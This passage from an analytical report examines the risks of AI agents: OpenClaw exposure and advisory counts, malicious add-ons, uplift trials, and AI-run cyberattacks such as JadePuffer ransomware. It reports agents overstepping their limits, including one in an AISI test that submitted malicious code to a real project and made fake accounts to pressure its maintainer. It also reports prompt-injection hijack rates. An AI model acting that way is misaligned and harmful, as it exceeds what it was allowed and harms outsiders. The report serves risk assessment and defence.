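Part of the increase was real. Censys's own count grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Even that total was probably too low, because the search covered the project's two earlier names and would have missed pages that already displayed "OpenClaw Control". About 22% of the installations that SecurityScorecard found nine days later had the new name.

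Most of the other differences come from the counting methods. Hunt.io's lower number covers only installations with a particular flaw, so it doesn't show a fall. Bitsight's covers 13 days, so an installation somebody tried for an evening counts as much as one that ran throughout. SecurityScorecard recognised installations by their icons, security certificates and domain names, and found an average of 1.4 at each address, so counting addresses gives a much lower number than counting installations.

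The figure of almost half a million is the least reliable. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks obtained it by searching Censys during an interview with VentureBeat, and said the same check had given 230,000 a week earlier. One week after the interview, CyberDesserts searched Censys and found 63,070. The number of installations is unlikely to have fallen by 87% in a week. CyberDesserts counted only machines that had responded since 30 March on the ports OpenClaw normally uses, while Maor's search may have included old records or looser matches.

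CyberDesserts calculates that exposure fell by about 53% between February and March, which it says is consistent with deployers updating their software or closing it off from the internet. The installations may not have become any safer, because an agent that no longer appears in scans keeps all its permissions. Some of the fall may also be due to a difference in method, since the February figure comes from SecurityScorecard's scanner and the March figure from Censys.

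A stranger can reach an exposed installation but cannot necessarily use it. Censys found that most still required a token. HackingPassion describes a scan in which O'Reilly found more than 1,800 control pages. Eight had no authentication, 47 had authentication that worked, and the rest were somewhere in between. But Xcitium says that many of the first 900 had no authentication. The share that a stranger could have taken over is therefore unknown, and it probably changed as people updated their installations.

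There is also little evidence of how many break-ins followed. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't show that the attackers got in through the agent. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers, recorded 52 requests for AI tools, including OpenClaw under its earlier names, between 10 March and 13 April. Those requests show that people were looking for such installations, but because they went to decoys, they don't show that anyone was harmed. Scans for exposed installations also miss an agent on a home laptop that can't be reached from outside, but such an agent can still be hijacked if it reads a hostile email.

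### Counting flaws and malicious add-ons

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) issued for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February, about four a day. Another 150 followed by the end of February, more than twelve a day, and 247 more by mid-April, about five a day.

The number of advisories depends on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities and how easily they can report them, as well as on how dangerous OpenClaw is, so the mid-February increase probably doesn't mean that OpenClaw briefly became three times as dangerous. Suwansathit and colleagues link the final group of advisories to a better reporting process and a larger community of researchers. The total also depends on what one includes. *ASTELD* cites public trackers that listed more than 100 advisories by April,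 and more than 10 entries in the main international register of software vulnerabilities.

The advisories contain especially little information about prompt injection. Only 11 of the 470 concern the text that the model reads, which is where an attacker would plant instructions. The small number may have more to do with the developers' policy of closing most prompt injection reports than with the size of the danger.

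In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied the security problems that users and developers report with OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and used two AI models to pick out 1,218 that might concern security. Human reviewers kept 162 of these, along with 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security matters on the project's GitHub page. Two annotators then matched each report to a standard list of software weaknesses, and a third person settled disagreements.

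Of the 521 weaknesses found, 184 (35%) involved access, such as gateways without proper authentication and agents that acted beyond their permissions. Leaks of sensitive information made up 18%, and failures to separate untrusted content from instructions made up 17%.

The 521 are labels, not incidents. The Reddit posts received about two labels each, since one post could describe an open gateway, a disabled sandbox and passwords in plain text. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that anyone could exploit the weaknesses. Some posts also pass on news instead of describing the writer's own installation, such as a quoted post about "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which appears to repeat O'Reilly's count. The study is good evidence of what worries people who discuss OpenClaw in public, but it cannot show how common each problem is among deployers, and it leaves out people who never noticed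 a problem.

The number of malicious add-ons is a closer measure of attacks, because somebody had to make and upload each one. The company Koi Security audited 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. By mid-February, about two weeks later, the number was 824, and *ASTELD* gives a later total of 1,184. The store was growing and the investigation was widening, so the increase doesn't show that the share of malicious add-ons rose. VentureBeat attributes 335 of the first 341 to a single campaign, ClawHavoc, so the early figure shows how much one campaign could upload to a store with little vetting.

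None of these totals shows how many people installed a malicious add-on. Download counts are an unreliable substitute because they can be inflated. MITRE describes a test in which researchers exploited flaws in the store to give their own add-on more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, which would have reassured a deployer who chose add-ons by popularity.

### Whether inexperience is the cause

Beginners seem likely to cause unintended harm because they are more likely to give an agent excessive privileges and configure it insecurely. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* names these two mistakes as the main routes by which attackers reach the system. SecurityScorecard also blamed misconfigured access controls, along with known exploits, for the exposure of OpenClaw systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed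 by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

The early scans don't fit this explanation well. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop at home and changes nothing will normally not appear in them, because the gateway accepts connections only from that laptop and a home router usually blocks connections from outside. To appear in a scan, a deployer generally has to rent a server, change a network setting or set up a proxy. In January, before the simple installers arrived, the people who did this probably knew more about computers than most. They were able to put an agent online, but either didn't know how to secure it or didn't take the time.

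Beginners may have set up a larger share of the installations in the later counts. About half of the 63,070 installations in late March were on the servers of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which had begun to offer easier ways to run OpenClaw that month. No scan records who set up an installation, so the larger share of beginners is a guess.

Reports disagree about how much the default settings are to blame. SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network "out of the box". *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis*, which checked that claim against the program's code, found it true only of the supplied configuration for Docker, which runs software in containers. An ordinary installation accepted connections only from its own machine, and the early February version refused to start on a wider network without a password or token. However, according to the same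 analysis, 78% of the exposed installations ran versions released before the software was renamed OpenClaw, and these may have been more permissive. SecurityScorecard's description may therefore be more accurate for many of the installations it found than for the version a new user would have downloaded at the time.

The project took the name OpenClaw only at the end of January, and SecurityScorecard published its report on 9 February, so many of these deployers were less than two weeks behind. That delay gives attackers enough time to strike, but it is not unusual for someone who has to install each update by hand, so the 78% is not necessarily a sign of neglect.

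How often a user's mistake leads to harm also depends on the software's defaults. A careless person who puts an agent on a public server will expose it if the software starts without a password, but will get an error message if the software requires one. Some flaws were beyond any deployer's control. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 77 advisories about OpenClaw's command filter to a single assumption, that the program could recognise a dangerous command from its text. Attackers found many ways to write the same command differently, so even an expert who had configured the filter perfectly would still have been at risk.

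*ASTELD* argues that the features that made OpenClaw accessible also created its worst vulnerabilities. It names the chat interface, the permanently running program with wide access to the computer, and the store to which anyone could upload. The argument is persuasive for wide access, because an agent that can do almost anything is both useful and dangerous. It is less persuasive for authentication, because a password on an internet-facing gateway adds very little difficulty for a beginner. Akhond and colleagues found 543 pieces of security advice in the Reddit comments, 27% of them about limiting what an agent can reach. They interpret the repeated advice as a sign that users are making up for missing safeguards, which they argue should be built in.

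Expertise seems to help least when an agent oversteps. Yue works on AI security, Boyd is a software engineer, and Andrew works for an AI company. Their cases show that knowing a lot about computers is not enough to prevent these accidents. Three cases can't show that experts have as many accidents as beginners, because a security researcher who loses her email is more newsworthy than a retiree who does, and has more people to tell. Steinberger told Information Age that the gym incident could have happened with any harness, and that the newest models from the leading developers usually refuse such actions.

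The developers of those models have also had accidents. In tests during the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and OpenAI's agents to those of four, according to RMIT's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies*.

Britain's AISI had a similar accident in July. Its staff gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Few deployers know more about the risks of agents than AISI, yet it had left this one able to reach outsiders. The conditions were unusual, though, because an ordinary customer's model would have had its safeguards on.

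AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it frequently said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Clearer instructions of the kind an expert might add made no difference here. Cutting off the internet connection would have stopped the attack, whoever wrote the instructions.

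## What agents add for deployers who intend harm

Unlike the people in the last section, who did harm by accident, a deployer who intends harm will turn off approval prompts and the sandbox. The danger then depends on how much more that person can do with an agent than without one, a difference researchers call uplift. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, which an agent can carry out itself because all the work happens on computers.

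### Two tests on the same challenges

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, ran for Britain's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with some background in cybersecurity, but none were expert attackers. Half could use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The participants' challenges included three complete attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a successful attack on a practice system.

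The chatbots had no statistically significant effect on how many people finished a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without help. AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

Small groups often differ by 18 points through chance alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 38% of 40 novices with a chatbot finished and 20% of 40 novices without one did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 37 points, so the result would be consistent with chatbots giving novices no help or a great deal of it.

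Novices gained most on the first tasks of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), a small case study of a beginner in hacking contests, also found that AI helped most at the start, by providing an overview and some structure. However, half of the RAND participants who had a chatbot met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

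RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model costs totaled less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their prompts and intervened only when a process hung.

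Both the model and the harness changed between the trial and the re-test, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the jump from almost no successes to a full score. In the trial, people put questions to models from 2025 and carried out the answers themselves. In the re-test, newer models did the work inside a harness. To separate the two effects, RAND would also have had to run the old models in Claude Code and give people the new ones as chatbots.

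The security company Forescout also switched from chat to agents when it repeated its test of whether someone with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit software flaws. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, some public models could now do both without elaborate prompting, but false positives were still common and only a few models could handle the harder tasks. The tests were a year apart, so in this case too the models themselves had improved.

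Installing one program gives a deployer both the model and the harness, so they have little reason to care which contributes more to the gain. The question matters more to anyone choosing controls, because a provider can withhold a model, but anyone can download the harness for free. Both probably contribute, since the same model's scores vary so much between harnesses.

No novices took part in the re-test, so it was also not a trial. Researchers typed the prompts, and they knew that the challenges had solutions. A beginner might give up when a process hangs, or fail to notice that the agent has gone wrong. In at least one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money.

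Nobody was defending the practice systems either. A company under attack may notice the intruder and cut off access, and Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need defenders who can do this. So they limit their real-world conclusion to unpatched systems. They think novices will very soon be able to attack many of these, if they can't already.

### Why finishing every step matters

An attack usually takes several steps and fails if any one of them fails. The following example uses invented numbers to show why help with the first step can make little difference while an agent makes a large one. It assumes five steps with independent chances of success.

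| Invented scenario | Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 40% | 1% |
| Novice with a chatbot | 80% at the first step, 40% at the rest | 2% |
| Novice with an agent | 90% | 59% |
| Novice with an agent, against one strong defence | 90% at four steps, 5% at one | 3% |

The chatbot doubles the novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, but a trial with fewer than a hundred people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect that increase. The agent performs every step, so its advantage multiplies from one step to the next.

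A single strong defence removes most of that advantage. An attacker who can try 1,000 targets with little effort would still break into about 590 if they lacked the defence and 33 if they had it, so it makes sense for the attacker to look for weak targets. The real numbers are unknown, and an agent that retries failed steps may do better than this example suggests.

### Wide reach against weak targets

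A campaign in early 2026 followed this pattern closely. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write the software. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium.

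The firewalls had control pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. From there the attacker reached the internal networks of several organisations and took complete databases of login details. Almost all harder attacks failed, and when a target resisted, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems and describe one victim's most important machines as "well-protected".

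Amazon's account is good evidence that AI can extend an unskilled attacker's reach, but weaker evidence about agents. The attacker mainly used the AI services to plan and write code, and struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan, which an agent might have handled better.

Coding agents did more of the work in a case from June. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. His inexperience still showed in the serious flaws he left in his own work.

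Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious campaign, one of the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. He got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on his list. He took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management service, then built a website where anyone could look up people linked to the political movement he opposed. For a month he ran all this on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so he did not pay for the model.

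Anthropic concludes from such cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases better support the narrower claim that one person can now do work that used to take a team. Nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI. Another group in the same report attacked about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates, but this only weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion, because both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

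Anthropic also says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what a typical malicious user achieves. Even in these cases, people chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step of the operation.

### Whether expertise still predicts danger

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

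The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The correlation for the user's technical expertise was similar, at 0.28, after Guru and colleagues removed expertise from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. Each factor therefore accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk (the square of the correlation). The median account used 16 techniques, which five years ago might have suggested a well-funded and experienced group.

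The weak correlations suggest that a long list of techniques is weaker evidence of an expert attacker than is often assumed, but they don't prove that expertise has stopped mattering. All 832 users had already done enough to get banned, and differences within such a selected group tend to predict less than differences across the whole population. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not whether the user succeeded.

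The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but users were also asking for more help inside networks they had already entered. Such requests were still unusual. About 69% of the users had Claude help build their tools, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

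People who used only the chat window had much the same risk scores as people who used only coding agents, which is some evidence against the idea that agents are what make attackers dangerous. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, and the groups without agents may have been too small to show a difference. Product choice is also only a rough guide to whether someone has an agent, because some customers who connect to Claude through its programming interface build their own harnesses.

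Guru and colleagues argue that the harness an attacker builds, which they call scaffolding, will increasingly separate the most dangerous users from the rest. Their main example is a state-sponsored spying campaign from late 2025, which scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, but its operators had set up Claude Code to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. The argument is plausible but relies heavily on that one campaign. If it is right, the advantage may not last, because anyone can now download attack software that does much of the same job, according to Anthropic's September report.

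### Agents that attack on their own

Some attackers have left an agent to work without supervision, with mixed results. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent orders over Telegram to Hermes Agent, the free harness described earlier, which was running a DeepSeek model. Together, the attacker and the agent tried to break into more than 460 targets.

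The agent worked with some independence. In a session in May 2026, it tried to exploit a flaw in one program, judged the remaining targets not worth pursuing and looked for a more promising flaw. It found one in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which ran on more than 25,000 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked some 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. None of its attacks worked, because the systems required a login or lacked a setting the attack needed.

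The attacker had more success working by hand with conventional tools, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other machines. He describes himself as a security researcher, and he had the expertise to succeed where his agent failed. Unit 42 nevertheless thinks the agent failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to it. It also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target selection in minutes.

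Unit 42 learned all this because the agent made the kind of mistake that can expose any deployer's secrets. When asked over Telegram to share some files, it made the attacker's entire home folder public, including his access keys, target lists and the agent's own logs.

Hermes appeared again in July, in an intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) examines 585 files from a server the attackers had left open. Logs show that Hermes, with its approval prompts turned off, searched the ministry's machines, looked through personnel records and sought higher privileges. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry did not respond to questions and that Thai officials announced stronger defences against attacks involving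 AI agents.

How much the agent contributed is unclear. Hunt.io says the agent largely drove the attack, but the folder of agent results that Hunt.io describes contained five log files, all about exploring machines the attackers could already reach. Nobody has established how the attackers first got in, and there is no sign that the files the agent listed left the ministry. The server also held a custom backdoor and scripts written for the ministry's systems, so the attackers had either considerable expertise or a lot of AI help with programming.

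The best-known claim of an autonomous attack concerns an operator that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by an AI model. In late June the agent entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

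Sysdig's evidence that a model did this work is strong. The commands came with explanations of why each was worth running, which is common in AI-written code. After one login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have read the error and written a correction. It also responded sensibly to ordinary sentences that somebody had planted on a target, which a fixed script would have ignored.

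The evidence that the model ran the whole operation is weaker. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had set up the servers and chosen the victim. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found during the attack, so somebody had probably obtained it earlier. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it doesn't know how much the operator had decided in advance.

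The attack was badly executed as extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin's technical documentation. The model may have copied it from its training data, although the address also belongs to a real account that has received money. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks these mistakes point to an unskilled operator. If he is right, the agent enabled an amateur to destroy a company's data but not to run a viable extortion business.

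Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July with new ransomware aimed at the files of trained AI models. Sysdig disclosed no further victims, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the two episodes show one operator's persistence but are weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

Google announced a "first" of its own in November. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' tools succeeded on their own, but operated quickly instead of stealthily and left obvious traces. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the exploited flaws already had patches. Companies define "autonomous" differently, and each has a commercial reason to announce a first, so what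 the agent did and to whom matters more than the label.

Recent attacks suggest that agents can breach real systems as well as practice ones. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The usual success rate is probably lower, because governments are less likely to learn of failed attacks. In December Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider in which the intruder reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). Defenders who need an hour to respond to an alarm would have been too late to stop it.

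*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 published cases by 17 November. It lists 146 as confirmed and the rest as less certain. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and security companies now look for AI much harder than they did in 2024. Even so, the rise from 16% of reported cases in 2025 to 45% in 2026 fits the move from chatbots to agents.

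The published cases probably also make attackers with agents seem clumsier than they are. Amazon, Unit 42 and Hunt.io all made their findings because an attacker's files were open to the internet. Attackers who protect their servers appear less often in such reports, and they may be more expert and more successful.

### Evidence that experts gain more, or that nobody does

Comparisons differ on whether AI helps novices most. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a three-day contest with 36 security challenges. Its *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human direction with 958 that used none. Experienced teams gained most only in speed, although press coverage concluded that they had gained most overall.

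| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to teams without | Speed with AI, relative to teams without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI made the best teams much faster at challenges they could often have solved anyway. Among all teams, it made a larger difference to whether they solved a challenge. Someone who couldn't otherwise carry out an attack gains more from being able to do it than from saving time, so these results don't contradict RAND's suggestion that novices gain most.

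*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops that nobody stopped. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

The contest is a weaker test than RAND's trial because teams chose whether to use AI. People who can set up an agent for a hacking contest are probably more expert than the average entrant, which would inflate AI's apparent benefit. The ranks are also based only on contest results, with no separate measure of experience. If the top 5% means 5% of the 120 AI teams, the figure of 4.1 comes from about six teams. The models are a year old, and the newer ones in RAND's re-test had no comparable trouble with hard challenges.

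In biology, the evidence that AI helps novices is even weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure used in virus research. Some could use chatbots and others only the internet. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the whole workflow.

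With so few successes in either group, the trial could have missed a real effect. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots reduced success, to 2.62.

Novices did much better with AI when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI access raised their accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The contrast suggests that physical work is a separate barrier. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but the novice still has to carry it out by hand and recognise when something looks wrong.

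Neither biology study tested the kind of agent RAND used in its re-test, so they can't show what a novice could do with one in 2026. The studies do give a reason to expect less help from agents in a laboratory than in a computer attack. In RAND's re-test, the agent carried out the steps that people had failed to carry out themselves. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the steps unless they can give the agent control of automated equipment.

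### The barriers that remain

Agents mainly remove the need for expertise in carrying out known attacks on poorly protected computers. They also remove much of the labour, so one person can attack hundreds of targets. The evidence for the labour saving is stronger because the saving appears in almost every real case, including those where the attackers were already experts. The best evidence on expertise is still RAND's re-test, supported by a few cases in which the attackers' mistakes suggest they knew little.

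Good defences still stop many attacks. The systems that withstood the agent in Unit 42's case and the attacker in Amazon's had ordinary protections, such as up-to-date software and a required login. Defences will probably stop fewer attacks on organisations that are slow to install updates, because models keep improving and the strongest open-weight ones trail the leading models in cyberattack skill by only about half a year. Defenders can also use agents, and no study cited here measures which side gains more.

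An attacker also needs a model that won't refuse harmful requests. In Unit 42's case, OpenAI's safeguards refused requests that broke its rules, and the company disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The attacker had done most of his work with DeepSeek's model, which Unit 42 thinks he chose because it had fewer restrictions. When one provider refuses, an attacker therefore loses some time and may have to use a less capable model.

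Breaking into a computer is also only part of most cybercrimes. Someone has to choose a target, recognise what is valuable, collect the money and avoid arrest. The JadePuffer operator seems to have failed to collect the money, and several others failed to hide what they were doing. Criminals who already know how to do these things may therefore gain more from an agent than curious beginners do. People who only want to cause damage or expose their political opponents don't need to collect money, so they face lower barriers.

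Cheaper attacks also make more targets worthwhile. A small charity or a local business was once safe partly because an expert's time was too valuable to spend on it. Anthropic argues in its September report that agents make such targets profitable, and these organisations often have nobody to install software updates.

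## How to judge the risk a deployer poses

A deployer's level of expertise is not a reliable sign of the risk they pose. A security researcher lost control of her inbox, and a beginner broke into 14 companies with the help of agents. A model provider or employer deciding how much freedom to give a deployer needs a deployer risk profile that covers what the deployer wants, how well they can control the agent, whether anyone can hold them responsible, and what the agent can access.

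### The parts of a profile

Intent is a person's purpose in running the agent. The relevant intent is that of whoever gives the agent orders, who may not own the account. Even a perfect assessment of Anthropic's customers would have missed the activist who used access keys stolen from them.

Competence is the ability to limit an agent and notice when it goes wrong. It reduces the risk from someone who means well but can increase the risk from someone who means harm, so a competence score can't be used to judge risk without some idea of intent. Signs of hacking expertise are also weaker evidence of risk than they seem, since Anthropic found that the number of attack techniques a banned account used barely predicted its risk score.

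Accountability depends on whether victims or the authorities can find the deployer and make them pay. A hospital has a known address, a licence it could lose and usually insurance. A retiree is easy to find but may be unable to cover a large loss, and the owner of a throwaway account may be impossible to find. The prospect of paying gives deployers a reason to be careful, but it does less to prevent hijacks, because someone else carries them out. Compensation also cannot make leaked medical records private again.

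An agent's reach depends on which actions it can take and how far it can decide how to act. IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, calls these the agent's "action-space" and its autonomy in its guidance for organisations, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Tools and permissions determine the action-space, and instructions and human involvement determine the autonomy.

An agent's autonomy can be high or low regardless of how many tools it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. Another agent might have many tools but keep stopping to ask for advice. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Developers can choose the level separately from the model's capability, so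 a more capable agent doesn't have to be more autonomous.

### From profile to expected harm

A simple formula turns the profile into an estimate:

Expected harm = chance of a bad action × severity × chance that nobody stops or reverses it in time

An agent can take a harmful action because its deployer intends it, because the agent makes a mistake, or because an outsider hijacks the agent. The severity of the harm depends on the model's capability and the agent's permissions.

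Banks estimate loan losses in a similar way, multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would lose and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists giving their own views, adapt that method to agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars within reach. They include detection and repair in severity, but the formula above treats them separately because different controls act on them.

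*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a different formula, which multiplies the chance of failure by exposure, authority and propagation. Starting from failure is a drawback because, as *R-BED* (2026) points out, misuse can cause harm without any technical failure. If a ransomware gang's agent worked perfectly, a formula that counted only failures would score its risk as zero.

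The chance of a bad action grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. If each step independently has a chance *h* of causing harm, Nagaraj and Lee give the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps as 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. For illustration, if *h* is 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. More autonomy therefore raises the chance of a bad action, as well as reducing the chance that someone will intervene.

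Whether an agent is hijacked depends heavily on what it reads. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports 33,814 test runs in which researchers planted hostile instructions. The attack took effect in 20.4% of the runs where the agent read the planted text, but in only 0.2% of those where it did not. An agent that avoids outside text can still make errors. In a related set of tests on whose instructions an agent should follow, it went wrong in 7.1% of runs without having seen the misleading text, because an agent can pay the wrong party without being told to. The researchers built these tests around hazards, so everyday rates are probably lower.

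People can stop a bad action before it takes effect or repair the damage afterwards, and *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates these possibilities separately. Suppose an approval prompt stops half of all bad actions, and the deployer notices 80% of the rest in time and can repair the damage from half of those. Then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 30% of bad actions cause lasting harm. If the actions are irreversible, such as sending a private file to a stranger, the share rises to 50%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers can directly measure this share and control it through design, for example through the speed of a kill switch.

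Nagaraj and Lee prove that in their model no amount of monitoring makes up for irreversible harm, so the only solution is to make the action impossible. They assume that human review cannot catch the irreversible action, so their proof doesn't rule out an approval prompt that reliably holds a payment until somebody agrees to it.

Multiplying averages can also make the formula's result too low. An attacker who hijacks an agent makes a bad action more likely, looks for the most valuable accounts and hides the evidence, so all three factors rise together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of cases but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of cases. Calculating the harm from intent, error and hijacking separately and then adding the results is safer.

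### Four deployers of the same agent

The next table applies the formula to four people or organisations that run the same agent for a year. All the numbers are invented, and each row covers only the most costly harm that deployer could cause.

| Deployer | Costliest kind of harm | Chance of a bad action | Severity | Not stopped or reversed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree sorting email | Hijack through a hostile email | 2% | $10,000 | 90% | $180 |
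| Hospital answering patients | A dangerously wrong answer | 50% | $400,000 | 10% | $20,000 |
| Verified security tester | An attack outside the agreed test | 5% | $1,000,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Anonymous new account | A deliberate attack | 1% | $200,000 | 90% | $1,800 |

Expected harm varies more than a hundredfold between deployers of the same agent. The factor that matters most and the control that would help also differ.

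| Deployer | Dominant factor | Kind of control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Retiree | Nobody stops or reverses the action | Software defaults that hold outgoing messages for approval and keep deleted mail recoverable |
| Hospital | Chance of error, repeated over thousands of replies | Testing before release, and a limit on which questions the agent may answer |
| Security tester | Severity, because the agent can break into real systems | A network boundary around the systems the client agreed to have tested |
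| Anonymous account | Chance of bad intent, which nobody knows | Conditions for access to the model, and monitoring of requests by its provider |

The retiree's main problem is that nobody is watching the agent, which makes both errors and hijacks more harmful. If the agent also has a 10% chance of deleting $500 worth of irreplaceable mail, the same 90% adds $45, bringing the total expected loss to $225. Defaults that reduced the 90% to 30% would cut the total to $75 without the retiree having to learn anything about security.

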